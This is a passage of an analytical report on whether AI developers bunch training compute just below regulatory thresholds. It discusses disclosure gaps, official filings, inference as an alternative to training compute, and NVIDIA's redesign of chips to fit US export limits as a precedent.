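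Developers are also disclosing less about how they train their models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most compute-intensive systems. Epoch can still estimate compute from other evidence, but with wider margins of error. Even in 2023, Epoch had compute figures for only 44 of 70 notable models.

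Selective disclosure could create a false sign of bunching. A developer slightly below 10^25 has more reason to publish its figure than one slightly above, because the figure shows that it owes no extra duties. An analyst who used only published figures, to avoid Epoch's estimation errors, might find a surplus below the threshold even if no developer had changed a training run.

### Developers' statements and official filings

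At least one developer has stated publicly that its models are below the EU threshold. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two language models, puts the larger one at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP and notes that neither triggers the stricter European duties. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 22 times higher, so it is very unlikely to have influenced the larger model's size.

The report is more informative about how much the compute count depends on the estimation method. Its developers measured how efficiently their chips ran during parts of the training, which gave a total about 2.2 times as high as the usual assumption of 30% efficiency would have. They reported the higher figure. A developer near the threshold could instead assume 30% efficiency and report less than 7 × 10^24 operations rather than 1.5 × 10^25 for the same model.

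A blog post by humanxai (2026) comes closest to recommending avoidance. It advises companies that adapt existing models to set a hard limit on compute below the regulatory threshold, and to treat going over it as a business decision. The post gives no example of a company that did so. It also misstates the law, citing fines of up to 7% of turnover when the maximum for these duties is 3%. Like the safety consultant's remarks about chemical stocks, the post shows that advisers have thought of the strategy, but humanxai, unlike the consultant, does not claim that the practice is common.

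Some companies have asked lawmakers to raise the threshold. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, recommends this and calls 10^25 too blunt. It also says that developers have no technical way to isolate the compute used to generate the synthetic data that ends up in a model's training set. If so, they can't calculate their exact compute use as the EU defines it. Lobbying for a higher threshold suggests that crossing it is burdensome, but a company can lobby without shrinking any of its models.

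European officials should have better data because they receive developers' notifications. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. A search in late 2026 found no such list. A list would help correct Epoch's estimates for models above the threshold, but it would not show how many models are just below it, and the article does not require the list to include compute figures.

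The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers, according to a lawyer's account (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Because the Office can demand compute documentation, it could test for bunching more accurately than any outsider, but nothing suggests that it has done so.

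Filings under California's law don't have to state training compute, and the New York and Illinois laws are not yet in effect.

Officials have to trust the compute figures they receive from developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to enforce compute rules, finds that no existing regime can independently verify by technical means that reported training compute is accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run.

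### Other reasons to train with less compute

Even if many models fell below a threshold, their developers might have had ordinary commercial reasons. Smaller models are cheaper to run, and most large companies sell them alongside their biggest ones. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below 10^25 because they are small, although the company's larger models were well above it. Better training methods also let developers reach the same performance with less compute, and American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese developers can buy.

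Developers can also spend more compute on inference (running a trained model to answer questions), which doesn't count as training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could regulate inference, cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify four ways to get leading capabilities from a model below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model, and using unusually large amounts of inference. A company could use any of these to avoid a law, but each can also save money or improve a product.

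Inference already takes up a large share of the industry's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between inference and research, including training, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Its user base of around a billion people is an obvious reason for the change. Epoch also estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025 equaled 1.7 million of NVIDIA's H100 chips. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips could perform 10^26 operations in under two days. Lack of compute would therefore not explain a run just below 10^26 operations at a company of that size, but such a run would also be a small part of the company's work.

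In principle, a bunching test can distinguish these explanations from avoidance, because cheaper inference or better training methods should lower compute across a wide range, with no special effect at exactly 10^25. But a low count of models above the threshold or a single model below it can't distinguish them.

### Chips designed to fit under export limits

The closest documented case in AI concerns hardware. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and score at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance. The score is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. NVIDIA's A100 met both conditions, with 600 gigabytes per second and a score of 4,992.

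Within about a month, NVIDIA announced the A800 for Chinese customers. It had the same processing performance, but NVIDIA had cut the data rate to 400 gigabytes per second by leaving only 8 of the chip's 12 links active. The company said openly that the chip met the government's test. It later did the same with the more powerful H100, whose Chinese version, the H800, kept a processing score more than three times the limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

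The Commerce Department responded in October 2023 by dropping the data-rate condition, which brought both Chinese versions under the controls. The new rule restricted chips by their processing score and by how much performance they packed into each square millimeter. NVIDIA then designed chips to fit the new limits:

| Chip | Relevant limit | Chip's score | Margin below the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
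| H20, for data centers | 2,400 | 2,368 | 1.3% |
| RTX 4090 D, for gaming PCs | 4,800 | About 4,700 | 2% |

The H20 was also below the limits on performance density. It was much slower than the H100 at processing but had more memory and faster access to it, which made it useful for inference. In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit to enable AI in China, she would put controls on it the next day. The government began requiring a license for the H20 in April 2025, and NVIDIA said it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. That summer the government agreed to license sales in return for 15% of the revenue.

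NVIDIA changed its products soon after each rule, and two of them ended up within about 2% of a limit, which leaves little doubt that this was intentional. The case shows that a major AI company will design products around a regulatory limit when enough money depends on it.

NVIDIA had much more at stake in the chip limits than a developer has in a compute threshold. A chip above the limit needed an export license that the government would probably refuse, so NVIDIA stood to lose a market that had supplied roughly a fifth to a quarter of its data center revenue. A developer that crosses 10^25 or 10^26 may still sell its model everywhere, and the extra duties might cost it millions of dollars rather than billions.

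NVIDIA could also sell Chinese customers a weaker chip while still selling the full version elsewhere. A developer usually trains one large model for all its markets, so using less compute for training would weaken the product for every customer. It could train a second, smaller model for Europe or keep the larger one out of the EU, but the smaller model would then have to compete there with rivals' full-size models.

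NVIDIA's first redesign also reduced only the data rate, not the processing power. An AI developer would find it harder to cut training compute without cutting what customers pay for. The nearest equivalent would be to move work from training to inference.

Finally, NVIDIA publishes detailed specifications because chip buyers need them, so anyone can calculate how far a chip falls below a limit. The Commerce Department could identify the A800 and H20 as soon as NVIDIA offered them for sale. But customers can use an AI model without knowing how much compute went into training it, and most leading developers don't disclose the amount.
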